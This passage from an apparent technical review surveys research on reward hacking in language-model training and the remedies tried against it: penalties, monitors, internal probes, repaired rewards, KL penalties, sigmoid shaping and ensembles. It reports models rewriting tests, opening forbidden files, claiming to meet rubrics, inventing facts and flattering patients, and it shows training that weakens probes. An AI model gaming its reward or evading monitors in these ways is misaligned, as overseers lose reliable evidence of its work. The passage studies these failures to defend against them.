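The immediate ratings hardly differ, so they would not have revealed the problem. Participants advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings ended up worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is direct evidence about gaming, because the study measured the rating and the true utility separately. However, people took part only in the evaluation, so it is still unknown whether human raters would give equally useful training scores after reading a simulated outcome.

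The method works by keeping the chatbot's claims out of the prediction of outcomes. A rater who has just heard a false promise expects a good outcome, but the simulator doesn't use the conversation. Its forecasts can still be wrong. When the chatbot's own smaller model did the simulating, true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, a modest loss. As Liang and colleagues argue, a chatbot has no incentive to distort forecasts it can't influence, but it could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator consistently overrates.

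How far ahead does the simulation need to look? Liang and colleagues proved that stopping after N steps changes the difference between two policies' estimated utilities by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The consequences of a shopping decision appear quickly, but advice about a career could require a much longer and less reliable simulation.

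Hindsight also changes the reward, because the same conversation can receive a different score. It is therefore better described as a new proxy than as guidance added to the old one.

### Critiques and error messages in training

Language models can also learn from feedback in words. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that reducing a critique to a single number throws away most of its information. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) keeps the numerical reward and adds written critiques, which the model uses to revise its answers during training. It aims to improve reasoning performance rather than reduce gaming.

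In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model rereads its failed attempt alongside runtime errors or a judge's comments and predicts what it should have written at each point. Training then teaches the model to make those predictions without the feedback. This improved accuracy and required fewer attempts on science, tool-use and programming tasks, but a model could also raise its accuracy by gaming the tests. When a task returns only a score, the method uses successful attempts as feedback for failed ones. If a successful attempt had gamed the test, the model would presumably learn the exploit from it.

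The method doesn't always improve accuracy either. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied it to writing programs for graphics processors, where it averaged 26.3% with execution feedback and 30.4% without. The version with feedback did worse in all three runs. This study, too, reports task success.

According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), critiques tied to a particular error help a model that teaches itself in this way, but showing it the full reference solution has little effect. The review also discusses leakage, in which a model learns shortcuts that depend on information available only in training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) looked for leakage by counting words such as "hint" and "secret" in an agent's messages. These words became more common during training, when the agent had hints, but not meaningfully more common when researchers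 tested it without hints. The count can't detect an agent that relies on a hint without mentioning it, and leakage isn't the same as gaming.

A critique can also pass on its author's mistakes. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses critiques to make training more efficient, warns that training may reinforce a judge's biases. When critiques earn reward, models can also game them. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that their judge began repeating identical criticisms.

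*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did measure gaming. The study trained models on open-ended science questions, and a judge scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Before reinforcement learning, a larger teacher model that could see the rubric guided a student model that couldn't. The student wrote its own answers and learned, at each token, to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. For comparison, another student imitated complete answers that the teacher had written with the rubric in view. Both students then went through reinforcement learning with the rubric score as the reward.

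After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases about meeting the rubric or being correct flagged 75.2% of the answers from the student that had imitated complete answers. It flagged 1.7% from the student that had received token-by-token guidance. One flagged answer claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric, and the judge gave it full marks. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone.

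| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The student with token-by-token guidance scored higher both before and after regrading, so it wasn't just earlier in the same decline. Both teachers had seen the rubric, so the difference must come from how the students received the guidance. Perhaps the teacher's complete answers contained remarks about satisfying the criteria, and reinforcement learning then amplified them, as it did with the gamed examples in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles.

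The second row of the table is limited evidence because the researchers regraded only flagged answers. With 1.7% flagged, the average could hardly have fallen by more than 0.017, and other kinds of gaming would have gone unnoticed. The gap was also much smaller in the study's main results for the same questions, where a different judge checked every answer and gave no credit for empty claims. There, token-by-token guidance led 0.735 to 0.682 for three-billion-parameter students and 0.829 to 0.815 for seven-billion-parameter students.

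## Does a penalty aimed at the exploit work?

Unlike potential-based shaping or a cap on the reward, a penalty aimed at the exploit adds information that the proxy reward lacks about which behaviour makes it diverge from the true reward. Shaping leaves the exploit's advantage over intended behaviour unchanged, and a cap limits the reward from both in the same way. How well the penalty works depends on how reliably the designer can detect the exploit and how much reward the learner can earn without it.

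### What the penalty measures in the cleaning gridworld

Osei first trained the cleaning robot on the sensor's count of clean cells plus a potential-based term for approaching dirt or the bin. The robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none, and the sensor's final count was 23. With a penalty added, the robot delivered two of the four patches and covered none, but the final count was again 23, so a designer who watched only the sensor could not have told the two robots apart.

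In the penalised version, the reward at each step was the change in the number of clean-looking cells, plus the shaping term, minus twice a cost. The cost was 1 for each patch covered with a rug, and 1 more if the robot was still carrying dirt at the last step. Over a whole episode, each patch adds the following amounts:

| What happens to the patch | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
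| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the first number is the sum of the other two. The robot can carry only one patch at a time, so no patch counts twice, and adding up all four patches gives

proxy = true + cost

for any policy, where "proxy" means the gain in the sensor's count over the episode. The cost therefore measures the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. If we ignore shaping and discounting, a penalty with weight λ turns the training reward into

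proxy − λ × cost = true + (1 − λ) × cost

Without a penalty, the agent earns as much for a rug as for a delivery. At λ = 1, the training reward equals the true reward, and at λ = 2, the value Osei used, the agent loses a point for each rug.

As Osei stresses, the robot never receives the true reward during training, but a designer who can measure the cost can also compute the true reward by subtraction. The experiment is best read as showing what a penalty can do with a perfect detector, which most designers don't have.

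The identity also guarantees that true ≥ proxy − K in every episode if a rule ends the episode or blocks the robot's actions before the cost can exceed K. A robot with a proxy gain of 3 and a limit of K = 1 must have delivered at least two patches. Osei has not yet trained a robot under such a rule. Blocking the rug action would be easy, but undelivered dirt becomes a cost only at the last step, when it is too late to block anything.

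Osei checked the identity on both trained robots, but the reported results contain two small errors. The penalised robot had a proxy gain of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. It used no rugs, so it must have picked up a patch and never delivered it, yet Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment. The unpenalised robot has a reported gain of 2, but the grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells and the final reading was 23, which implies a gain of 3.

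The timing of the penalty may explain the undelivered patch. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while the penalty of 2 comes only at step 40. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is at least 14 steps away counts for less than 1. Picking up dirt early in an episode therefore increases the robot's discounted return even if it never delivers the dirt. The robot also can't observe how many steps remain. A robot that had learned the route would still have scored higher by delivering the patch.

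For these results, Osei trained one robot of each kind and used the same layout in every episode. The penalised robot also had demonstrations and longer training. In an earlier version that Osei mentions, new experience gradually overwrote the stored demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries then fell back towards the unaided level. This suggests that the penalty removed the reason to hide dirt, while the demonstrations taught the robot to deliver it.

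### When does honest work pay?

With an imperfect detector, the size of the penalty matters more. Suppose gaming always earns a reward of R, while an honest attempt earns R with probability q and otherwise nothing. The detector flags a share t of gamed answers and a share f of honest ones, and each flag costs λ. Gaming then averages R − λt and honest work averages qR − λf, so honest work scores higher when

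λ(t − f) > (1 − q)R

The left side is the penalty multiplied by how much more often the detector flags gaming than honest work. The right side is the reward that honest work loses by failing. If the penalty equals the reward, the difference between the two flagging rates has to exceed the failure rate of honest work. A learner that honestly solves 90% of its problems needs a difference of more than 0.1, and one that solves 20% needs more than 0.8.

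*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives a similar calculation for a coding task. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 points when a monitor flagged its answer. It was solving about 35% of problems when gaming typically began. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, gaming earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points and honest work earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, gaming earns 1.4 and honest work 0.65. Gaming and honest work earn the same average when the monitor is right 82.5% of the time.

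A model that can check its own answers can also try honestly first and game the reward only when it is stuck. At that point, gaming yields R − λt and submitting a failed answer yields −λf. The failed answer is the better choice only if λ(t − f) exceeds R, which is impossible when the penalty is no larger than the reward, even with a perfect detector.

The condition also suggests that the incentive to game is stronger when honest reward is scarce. Wong and colleagues tested this by training without a monitor on hard and easy problem sets. On the hard set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, all runs ended in gaming. On the easy set, where it initially solved 49%, 60% of runs did, and gaming began about 70 steps later on average across the monitored and unmonitored runs. Doubling the length of the easy runs changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay gaming. They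 probably gave the model enough honest reward early on that it often didn't learn the exploit. They could not have made honest work the best policy, because without a penalty a successful exploit always gets at least as much reward.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found the same tendency more directly. They trained two small language models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. At first the models mostly failed to game the tests and turned to solving the problems instead. Later they went back to gaming the tests and succeeded. When Wu and Tang lowered the limit on how many correct answers could influence each update from 50 to 10, the models returned to gaming sooner. With easier problems and no limit, one of the two models never returned to it.

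### Penalties, clean examples and warnings

In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, cheating requires editing the puzzle or its test, so a simple program can detect it almost perfectly by comparing the files with the originals. The team compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from a small share of gamed examples.

The penalty reduced the reward for a gamed answer from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An honest solution still earned 1, and a failed test earned 0. The researchers also tried removing the gamed examples before training the model to imitate the rest, and adding a mild or a strict warning to the prompt. A further method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that allows the model to use the loophole, then removes it afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when told to.

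| Remedy | Gaming | True reward | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps rising | A check for edited files throughout training |
| Clean starting examples | Near zero | About 0.78, the highest | One check of every example |
| Mild warning | Below 20% | About 0.40 | A line in the prompt |
| Strict warning | Below 20% | Falls to zero | A line in the prompt |
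| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once the instruction is gone | Falls early, then partly recovers | A description of the loophole |

The warnings reduced gaming faster than the penalties did, but the model given the strict warning was no use because it didn't solve anything. The strict warning would have looked like a success if Khalifa and colleagues had reported only the gaming rate.

Larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. But even at p = 0.75, a gamed answer scores 0.25 and a failed one scores 0, so a model that can't solve the task still gains by cheating. The penalty can still work because training reinforces only the answers that score above their group's average. Suppose a group of eight answers contains three honest solutions, one gamed answer and four failures. The average is 3.25/8, or about 0.41, so training discourages the gamed answer. If the three honest solutions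 were failures instead, the average would be about 0.03, and training would reinforce the gamed answer. A partial penalty therefore becomes more effective as the model gets better at the task.

The penalty also reduced gaming on problems outside its training. Khalifa and colleagues tested the penalised models on HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, and on a set of harder problems from the website LeetCode. Larger penalties led to a smaller share of gamed solutions among those that passed the visible tests. This share fell from 0.38 without a penalty to 0.15 with the largest one on HumanEval, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the LeetCode set. On HumanEval, the models cheated by writing programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests, so the penalty reduced a form of cheating it did not target. However, 0.15 is still well above the model's rate of 0.03 before any of this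 training.

A language model did the counting in those tests, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81). Small differences between penalties may mean little for that reason, but the drop from 0.38 to 0.15 is too large to dismiss so easily. All the comparisons of remedies involved only one model.

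Starting from clean examples makes a model more likely to work honestly at first, but training still rewards cheating just as much. In a related test, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 starting examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were gamed. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in each case, but took longer to get there when fewer examples were gamed. Partial cleaning may therefore only delay cheating. The researchers recommend filtering the examples when a designer can verify them, and applying a penalty during training otherwise.

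### Monitors that make mistakes

Most exploits don't leave an edited file, so designers have to rely on a monitor, such as a language model that reads each answer or a probe that measures the model's internal activity. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested several monitors in an earlier benchmark, *Steering RL Training* (2025), in which they trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. The model could game the reward by replacing the function that tested its program. Without intervention, it did so on about 79% of evaluation problems.

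The researchers used each monitor either to apply a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer or to screen flagged answers out of training. A perfect monitor reduced gaming to about zero with the penalty and to 0.9% with screening. The remaining 0.9% surprised them. Some answers solved the problem but also replaced the test function. The monitor didn't flag these, so screening left them in training and the behaviour became more common. The penalty seems to have discouraged this related behaviour as well.

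Both models trained with the perfect monitor solved more problems than a model trained with no loophole at all, which the researchers could not explain. With less accurate monitors, penalties still reduced gaming more than screening did, but they also damaged coding skill more, because honest answers lost reward by mistake. When a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy set the penalty, gaming occurred in one of three runs, for an average gaming rate of 15%. When a probe set the penalty, no gaming occurred in any of the three runs, although the probe's accuracy during training was only 80%.

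The later study by Wong and colleagues found that the penalty gave much less protection. They used ten runs per setting, trained for twice as long, and set the monitors' thresholds to flag about 5% of honest answers in a validation set. Most runs still ended in gaming, whether the monitor setting the penalty was a probe or a language-model judge. Models trained with the probe's penalty solved slightly fewer problems than before training, and those trained with the judge's penalty solved only slightly more.

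The difference probably comes partly from the probes. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the exploit it was supposed to catch, whereas the later one was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on answers from three unmonitored runs of the same task and then repeated those runs with a penalty based on it, none ended in gaming. But the designer must first let a model learn the exploit to collect such examples, and repeating full training runs is expensive.

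A policy may also learn to satisfy the monitor instead of giving up the exploit. Testing the monitor before training can't measure this risk. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with purely random errors did at least as well as real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. Four language-model judges also performed about equally before training, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B.

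Very large penalties caused problems of their own, although the condition for honest work to earn more reward than gaming seems to favour them. Halving the penalty, or raising the threshold so that the monitor flagged fewer answers, left gaming as common as before. Doubling the penalty and making it proportional to the monitor's score suppressed gaming, but in 40% of those runs the model ended up giving only wrong answers. False alarms alone don't explain this collapse, so the condition must leave out a good deal about training.

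Wong and colleagues then applied their findings to two other tasks. In one, a patient describes symptoms and suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. The model earns 1 for matching a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient when the patient is wrong. Agreeing every time therefore earns an average of 0.75, so a model that gives the right answer less than about three-quarters of the time could do better by agreeing. Whether agreeing is a suboptimal strategy, as Wong and colleagues describe it, depends on how accurate the model is.

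In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for the number of facts, many of which it invented. For both tasks, the researchers lowered the monitor's threshold, accepted more false alarms, and added easier problems. They also used a more capable judge, or had the probe screen answers instead of penalising them.

| Task and monitor | Change in gaming, percentage points |
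|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | −22.4 |
| Medical chat, judge | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | −86.2 |

These changes are relative to training without a monitor. In the medical task, gaming fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. The probe did poorly on the biographies because it detected only about 30% of the gamed answers during the model's training, compared with 68% of those in its own training data. Easier problems and screening did not help in every case, and they made gaming slightly more common with the biography probe.

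### Penalties from the model's internal activity

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had much more success with an internal penalty in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their nine-billion-parameter model had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and a file the model was told not to open contained the exact value. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could earn the full reward without opening the file. Honest work and peeking therefore had the same maximum reward, and the penalty only had to make peeking score lower than honest work.

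For each answer, the researchers took the probe's highest score at any point in the text. They compared this score with those of the 31 other answers to the same puzzle and reduced the answer's reward in proportion to how far its score was above the average. Answers with below-average scores gained reward. So even when no answer in the group involves peeking, some honest answers lose reward while others gain it.

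Every version of the penalty suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly reached 0.96 to 0.98. In a control run that used the same penalty but replaced the probe with a random direction, peeking rose to 1.00, as in ordinary training, so the benefit came from what the probe detected and not from extra noise in the reward. Removing answers with peeking from training worked in only one of three runs, even though those answers could be identified exactly.

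The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, on which the model had not trained:

| Training on the number puzzles | Peeking in chess | Honest solutions in chess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the model's own activity | At most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

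In both the chess task and the number puzzles, the model can cheat by reading a forbidden file, so this result shows transfer only between closely related tasks. It is still better evidence than a low rate of peeking on the training task, because the model also solved more puzzles honestly than it did before training.

Fel and colleagues also checked whether the probe could still detect peeking after training with the penalty. Most versions of the penalty treated the probe's score as a fixed number, and with these the original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. In one version, training could also lower the score by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, and accuracy fell to 0.57, hardly better than guessing, even though peeking had stopped. A newly fitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so a designer who uses this kind of penalty should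 refit the probe before relying on it to detect peeking.

Wu and Tang used a more general detector that needed no examples of gaming in code. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday work, one about exploiting a measure and the other about doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two to get a "shortcut" direction. During training, they scored every answer along this direction and reduced the reward for answers that scored above average.

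Their more successful formula multiplied the reward by

1 − α × S(z)

where z is how far the answer's score lies above the group average, in standard deviations, and S(z) rises from one half towards 1 as z grows. At α = 1, a gamed answer loses at least half its reward but always keeps something. At α = 2, it loses everything or goes negative. Gaming fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between those two settings and then levelled off, which is what one would expect if the penalty has to wipe out the gain from gaming and not just shrink it.

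The table shows results at α = 2. Gaming rates come from tests where the models could still rewrite the evaluation, and coding scores from tests where they couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: gaming | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: gaming | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Loophole, penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
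| Loophole, penalty from internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The internal penalty did somewhat better than the judge, which had a deliberately general prompt. It also reduced gaming from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. But with either penalty, the models still gamed far more than they did after training without the loophole. Wu and Tang acknowledge that not letting the model edit the tests would be simpler and more effective in this set-up. They allowed it to make gaming easy to study.

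Penalizing above-average scores did little measured harm when there was no loophole, even though roughly half of the honest answers in a group score above its average. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama-3.2-3B solved 6.8% either way. A simpler penalty, which subtracted a fixed multiple of the score, lowered Phi-4-mini's result to 12.7% and reduced gaming much less.

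### Learning the correction from preferences

All these penalties require someone to describe the exploit, or at least gaming in general, before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead learns the correction from people's choices between two attempts at a task. The designer supplies a proxy reward and a reference policy, which need not be very good. The training reward is

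repaired reward = proxy + g

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, a learner trains on the current repaired reward. A rater then compares its attempts with those of the reference policy, the program updates g to fit all the comparisons so far, and the next round begins. If the learner finds an exploit, its attempts lose the comparison, and g changes before the next round.

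In an invented example, a car can merge onto a highway or block the ramp. The proxy reward is 10 for blocking and 8 for merging, but the rater prefers merging. The method assumes that the rater prefers one attempt to another with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first attempt's reward minus the second's. With these rewards, the predicted chance that the rater prefers merging is 12%. Subtracting 4 from the reward for blocking raises it to 88%. Adding 4 to the reward for merging would raise the prediction equally, but blocking would still score 10 and might outscore a third behaviour that the rater prefers to blocking.

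The method favours lowering rewards over raising them, so in effect it learns a penalty for whatever the proxy overrates. Where the proxy ranked two attempts wrongly, the method aims to lower the worse one's reward and leave the better one's unchanged. Where the proxy ranked them correctly, it aims to leave both rewards unchanged. These two preferences fade over the rounds, in case the proxy's real fault is that it underrates good behaviour.

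The researchers tested the method on traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations like those of Pan and colleagues, and on a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. By the last round, it had beaten the reference policy in all four and matched or beaten every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone. The same procedure was much less stable with an ordinary way of fitting preferences, so the bias towards subtraction contributed to the result.

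Each of these averages comes from three runs, and the preferences came from a simulated rater that had access to the true reward and made random errors. Human errors may be less random. A person who reads only an edited log, as in Lang and colleagues' example, could teach the program to penalise honest behaviour.

Under stricter assumptions, including error-free preferences, the researchers proved that once the learner's policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but it meets Skalse and colleagues' definition only if the comparison is limited to those two policies. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy earns little true reward.

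The repaired reward is also still a proxy, and further training can expose its remaining errors. With longer training on the final repaired rewards, performance held up or improved in the traffic and epidemic simulations but eventually got worse in the diabetes simulation. The diabetes proxy gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health, so it underrated good treatment. A method biased toward subtracting reward may be less suited to that kind of error.

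## Does capping or bending the reward curve limit over-optimisation?

A penalty works only if somebody can describe the exploit or recognise gamed answers. A designer who can do neither can still cap the reward or flatten its curve. Language-model researchers often call this reward shaping, but unlike the shaping terms discussed so far, it adds no information about which steps to take. It only applies a curve to a reward model's score for the finished answer, so if a gamed answer and an honest answer to the same prompt get equal scores, they also get equal rewards.

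### The penalty for drifting

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. In the standard set-up that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a copy of the starting model supplies the KL penalty for drifting away from it. Training then maximises

average score − λ × KL

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

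The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ). With λ = 0.1, a 2-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 485 million. An exploit that the starting model would produce once in a million answers can therefore still become the model's most common answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that designers want the model to move away from its starting point when the improvement is real.

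Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can also fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but still common enough for a policy to exploit despite the penalty. Suppose one answer in a million gets a score of 10,000 by mistake. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10 while adding only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence, even if its other answers don't improve at all.

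Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models they examined probably have light tails. With light tails, the KL penalty leads to good outcomes if the errors are independent of true quality, but they doubt this holds in practice. A limit on each answer's score also prevents the failure. If no score can exceed 1, an answer that appears one time in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average. A limit on the average score alone doesn't help, because a policy can still reach it through a few extreme answers.

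### A curve that flattens

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, by Fu, Zhao and colleagues, proposes a method called Preference as Reward, which trains the model on

sigmoid(r − r_ref), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt. Under the usual model of preferences, the new reward is the predicted chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the starting model's. The method for repairing rewards also assumes this model of preferences.

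| Lead over the reference, r − r_ref | Reward | Gain from the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.011 |

Fu and colleagues found that the predicted preference matched a separate judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8 and less well above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points, and the model can gain at most another 0.2 by raising its score further.

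The flattening also makes the drift penalty matter more as training goes on. The main experiments used a weak penalty (λ = 0.005). With this penalty, raising the lead from 4 to 5 is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2.3 nats of drift. With the raw score as the reward, the limit would be 200 nats.

The curve always rises, so it preserves the ranking of single answers to a prompt, but it can change the ranking of policies because a policy's return is an average over many answers. Suppose one policy always achieves a lead of 1, while another achieves 5 on half its answers and −1 on the other half. The second policy has the higher average before the sigmoid is applied (2 against 1), but the first has the higher average afterwards (0.73 against 0.63).

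The method therefore isn't potential-based, and it favours consistent answers over occasional very high scores. This helps if very high scores are mostly the reward model's mistakes, but hurts if they reflect excellent answers. The method also doesn't remove the incentive to use a reliable exploit. A policy that gains a lead of 5 on every prompt by gaming receives a shaped reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for an honest policy with a lead of 2.

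### Why some limits failed

Fu and colleagues compared several rewards by training the two-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with each one, for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. A language-model judge compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions. The win rates below are corrected for answer length, and 50% means no improvement.

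| Reward | Win rate | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Sigmoid of the lead | 70.8% | 1.3 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Averaged reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Standardised score | 0.0% | 3.5 |
| Clipped score | 0.0% | 3.4 |

The model trained on the raw score lost nearly every comparison. In one example, it was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and replied with a meaningless string of impressive technical words.

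Clipping the reward did no better. The limits were one standard deviation above and below the running average of the scores, so they probably rose along with the scores. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, scores above 3 bring no extra reward. Once the average reaches 6, with the same standard deviation, the reward keeps increasing up to a score of 7. Standardising the score has the same weakness and sets no cap. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score reduced gaming.

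Min–max scaling sets the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1. Each new high stretches the scale, so each additional raw point is worth less, much like a reward curve that gradually flattens. But a new high always earns the full reward of 1, and the win rate fell when the researchers trained for a second pass. It also fell with averaged reward models but stayed high with the sigmoid.

The logarithm of a sigmoid flattens at the top almost exactly as the sigmoid does, and raising the input from 4 to 5 adds 0.011 under both. Unlike the sigmoid, it has no lower limit, so a very bad answer can receive a large negative reward. Its centre was also higher, at the 85th percentile of the reward model's scores for the starting model's answers. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

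Where the curve bends also matters. A sigmoid applied to the raw score, without subtracting r_ref, did worse than the centred version. If typical scores are around 4, the model starts on the flat part of the curve, where the slope is about a fourteenth of its maximum. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper curve centred on a lead of 3. The model learned slowly at first and later gamed its reward. Nearly all of that curve's rise lies between leads of 2 and 4, where the predicted preference is already above 0.8, so the model got the most reward for improvements in the least reliable range.

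The contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% probably overstates what the sigmoid contributes, because the weak drift penalty did little to limit optimisation of the raw score. When Fu and colleagues raised λ from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score, the win rate improved. The table includes no raw-score run with the stronger penalty, so it doesn't show how close a well-chosen drift penalty would come to the sigmoid.

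### Less gaming or steadier training?

The main experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, alongside the language model. The critic estimates the return from a partly written answer, and training reinforces tokens that lead to a higher return than the critic estimated. Very large rewards make the return harder to estimate, and poor estimates can lead to erratic updates. A bounded reward may therefore improve the final model simply by keeping the critic accurate.

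Fu and colleagues support this explanation with a proof that bounded rewards limit the variance of the return to 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.999, the value they used, that limit is one million, which is too loose to explain much. Their set-up implies a much tighter limit of 0.25, because the sigmoid reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives only at the end of an answer.

In the training curves for one run that used the raw score and another critic-based method, the proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is the usual sign of gaming. The proxy reward then dropped to 1.7 and the win rate to 40%. Successful gaming would have kept the proxy reward high, so this later drop looks like a breakdown in training. With the sigmoid, the win rate stayed near 74%. The final difference in win rate therefore reflects both gaming and the breakdown.

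The sigmoid helped less with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares answers within a group instead of using a critic. Training Llama3.1-8B on the raw score lowered its win rate from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward rose. With the sigmoid, the win rate also fell as the proxy reward rose, but only to about 62%. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained gaming with either reward, and its final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

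Fu and colleagues interpret the smaller effect as evidence that a stable critic accounts for much of the benefit. But GRPO also divides the differences within each group by their standard deviation, which partly undoes the flattening. Suppose five answers have leads of 4, 4.25, 4.5, 4.75 and 5. After the sigmoid, the best and worst differ by only 0.011. After division by the standard deviation, the best answer is 1.24 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.41 for the raw scores. The effect should therefore be smaller under GRPO even if the critic played no part. Running GRPO without that division would help separate the two explanations.

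The 10-point gain on Llama3.1-8B can't come from a better critic, so the sigmoid also seems to reduce gaming somewhat. It is less clear how much it prevents gaming rather than delaying it. The method had little effect on the win rate of the best saved checkpoint, and its designers say it delays gaming and makes the timing of early stopping less critical. That is still useful because the reward levels off while the win rate is high, so developers can tell when to stop without repeated outside evaluations.

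Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that trains directly on preference pairs, reached a win rate of about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, well above either GRPO run.

### Asking several reward models

A curve discounts high scores whether or not the answers are gamed. An ensemble of reward models can be more selective, because its members may give a gamed answer different scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways to combine the members' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The example below uses invented scores and a multiple of 0.5.

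| Answer | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.8 from each | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Gamed, one model misled | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gamed, all models misled | 6 from each | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The average still ranks the gamed answer above the honest one when a single model is badly wrong. The other two rules rank the honest answer higher, but no rule helps if every model makes the same mistake.

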